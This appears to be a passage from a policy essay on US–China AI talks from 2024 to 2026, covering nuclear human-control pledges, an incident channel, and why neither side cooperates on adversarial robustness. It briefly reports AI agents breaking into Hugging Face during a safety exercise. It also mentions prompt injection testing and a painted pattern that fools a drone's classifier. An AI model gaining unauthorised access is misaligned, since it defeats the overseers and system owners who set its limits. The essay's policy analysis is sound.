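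No published survey appears to have asked experts in both countries to rank robustness among possible subjects for cooperation. A single question about "robustness" would not be very informative, because the same engineer might gladly share a proof but refuse to discuss a missile seeker. A better survey would have separate questions about theory, civilian defences, test methods and weapons in service, and would specify whether the expected attacker was a terrorist group or the other country's armed forces.

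## What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Between May 2024 and December 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and regular talks about AI's risks. Neither government has announced a plan to make the other's AI harder to deceive. This would be expected if rivals can cooperate on accidents but not on robustness, but also if no official had ever raised robustness, or if the two governments could agree on very little that was technical.

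### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the first agreement when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for care in developing military AI.

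The commitment to human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though later accounts sometimes describe it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command. Either side may still use a classifier to help judge whether an attack is under way, and the two presidents did not promise that such a classifier would resist false data. A president who ordered a launch because of a forged warning would still be complying with the commitment, since a human would have made the decision.

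### Trade officials take charge

Little further cooperation followed until Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent had already described a "protocol" meant particularly to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. In the remarks TAG24 reported, Guo spoke more generally of developing and governing AI.

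Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York on 20 September (Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)). China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists two results: a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

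The two sides' accounts of the September agreement match in substance and differ mainly in terminology. The White House said the presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and it named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence". Guo added two days later that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports.

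Bessent and He are responsible for economic policy, which probably limits what they can discuss. They can reasonably talk about an AI agent that breaks into a bank, but a plan to harden targeting software would need the defence ministries.

### What a warning would reveal

The governments have not published rules for the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. In a recent example, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the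 other.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents. She said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

A warning of this kind needs to reveal very little about robustness. Suppose a Chinese drone fires on an American patrol boat because smugglers nearby have painted a pattern on their own boat that confuses the drone's classifier. Beijing can say that the drone made a mistake and that no attack is under way. Describing the pattern would give Washington more reason to believe this, but it would also show American engineers how to confuse the drone. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information,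 and the cause of a military failure is among the most sensitive information they hold.

The channel can therefore reduce spillover harm without making either side's AI less brittle, which makes it easier for rivals to accept than joint work on the failures themselves.

### Testing models and keeping them from criminals

Robustness could still come up in the dialogue through other subjects. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would keep competing over AI but had to work together to reduce its risks (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

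An exchange on testing would probably touch on robustness, since testers usually try to get past a model's safeguards before its developer releases it. Each side might explain how it measures a chatbot's resistance to instructions planted in documents. This could benefit both militaries, which are turning to language models. The exchange would reveal much less about a drone's image classifier, which no company releases to the public.

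Bessent did not say whether officials would share only ways of scoring a test or also the attacks themselves, which are more sensitive. He was describing what he expected, not something the governments had already agreed to.

His earlier aim of keeping models from non-state actors could involve two kinds of protection. One is security against criminals who try to steal a model. The same measures hinder foreign spies, and the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Each government has reason to want this protection for its own laboratories, but may have mixed feelings about the other's laboratories having it.

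The other kind aims to stop criminals from misusing a model they can already access. This requires safeguards that withstand deliberate attack, and such robustness is close to a shared good.

Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are capable of hacking and trained on sensitive data, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Such controls would not require China to share its methods with anyone.

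### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

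The Chinese account is less specific. According to Global Times (2026), which relied on Xinhua, Xi said the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His reported remarks do not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

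Xi may have accepted the military point in private, or Bessent may have read a general remark about human control as a promise about weapons. Beijing is less likely to have been broadly reluctant to write about military AI, because a week later China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting stronger multilateral governance of it, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. But that statement supported a role for the United Nations, and Beijing may be more willing to make commitments through the UN than to Washington alone.

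Bessent's own wording also allows two very different readings. If humans must be involved in "any military decisions", an officer might have to approve each strike. If the rule covers only the launch of a "major military operation", one morning approval could let a thousand drones choose their own targets for the rest of the day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance.

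### "Nothing to do with competition"

CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could limit military AI together with China and still win the AI race. He replied that these were very different matters. The United States had to stay ahead, he said, but "there's nothing to do with competition" in agreeing that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

That is true only if both sides keep the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Suppose a drone network needs 5 seconds to find and attack a target by itself, and 60 seconds if an officer must approve. Neither side gains an advantage if both wait for approval, but if only the American network waits, the Chinese one can complete twelve attacks in the time the American one takes to complete one.

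An exchange of hardening methods between equals has the same property in the algebraic model, since it leaves the odds of victory unchanged. Bessent's reasoning would therefore support that exchange too. However, a promise about human involvement is easier to take back than a shared method. If Washington learned that China had removed its officers from the process, it could remove its own, but it could not make Chinese engineers forget a method it had taught them.

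Human approval also protects more against false alarms than against missed targets. If a drone mistakes a fishing boat for a missile craft and requests permission to fire, an officer can look at the picture and refuse, but if it overlooks a painted warship, it sends no request and the officer has nothing to check. A rule requiring approval for each strike would therefore guard against the error most likely to start a war by accident, while leaving each navy free to hide its ships from the other's drones. This makes human approval unusually attractive to rivals. It would protect much less if the officer approved only the operation as a whole, or if officers under pressure came to rely on the machine's recommendations, as Liao fears.

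In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for AI-based attacks. Frudd quotes him as saying that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Bessent was talking about cyberattacks, not deceptive inputs to military systems. But his remarks are some evidence that a senior official regards protection from Chinese AI as something to be won through competition, even though he thinks the two countries can agree on human control.

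### The November round

There is no clear public sign that the next round of the AI dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese financial press, still described the round as due that month and suggested that it turn to what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a meeting or a result. The officials may have postponed the round or met without publicity.

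Other talks went ahead in November. Officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The two militaries held a working group meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Later that month they met in Shanghai to discuss maritime safety and reviewed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)).

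The two countries can evidently sustain military talks aimed at avoiding accidents. These talks would be a natural place to discuss what happens when a patrol drone misidentifies a boat, though nothing in the Chinese account of them concerns AI.

The table sorts the AI items by subject.

| Subject | American officials | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
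| Human control of other military decisions, November 2026 | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi spoke of human control of AI in general |
| Incident warning, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Non-state actors, May 2026 | An aim of the talks, according to Bessent | Absent from Guo's reported remarks |
| Testing practice, November 2026 | Bessent expected an exchange | Absent from Xi's reported remarks in Shenzhen |
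| Robustness against each other | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |

Both governments have confirmed only the nuclear statement and the incident channel. Neither requires them to exchange a technical method.

### Why robustness is missing

The two governments have agreed on procedures but have announced no technical cooperation on military AI of any kind. If competitive value alone kept robustness out, we would expect joint technical work on reliability, such as helping each other's drones see through fog. The agreements so far therefore leave out technical work in general, rather than covering work on accidents and leaving out only robustness. Fear of strengthening a rival could explain this too, but so could several other things.

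Mistrust is one possible explanation for the limited agreements. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought September's modest results might be close to the most that the two countries' relations would allow. He said competition complicates talks because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Such mistrust would keep agreements shallow on every subject, which fits the record, but it would not affect robustness in particular.

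According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials saw AI safety talks as a source of insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If Chinese officials think Washington wants the talks for that reason, they would be wise to keep their military AI out of them. This may apply especially to any subject that exposes weaknesses.

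Chip controls are a constant source of friction. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) treats American calls for cooperation on AI as inconsistent with such restrictions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. The presidents met despite the dispute, so it does not prevent all agreement on AI, and it does not obviously explain why Beijing would accept an incident channel but reject work on robustness. The connection is closer for Washington, because a government that restricts chips to slow China's AI is unlikely to send engineers to improve it.

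The difficulty of verification only partly explains why the United States and China have not agreed to more. It is a good reason not to swap secret methods, since neither side could tell whether the other had held back its best. But the two presidents endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons without announcing any way to check it. A similarly general promise by each country to test its own nuclear warning software against false data would have been no harder to verify.

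Low priority is the remaining explanation, and it has the most support in the public record. The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and the presidents also had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss. Economic officials lead the AI dialogue. Liao told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war, and without them it is hard to persuade a president to spend time on image classifiers.

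Low priority and competitive value may also combine to keep robustness off the agenda. An official who expects the Pentagon to object to a topic may never propose it, so outsiders would see no dispute. If one government asked the other to promise to test its warning software against false data and was refused, that would be stronger evidence that robustness itself was the obstacle. There is no public sign that either has asked.
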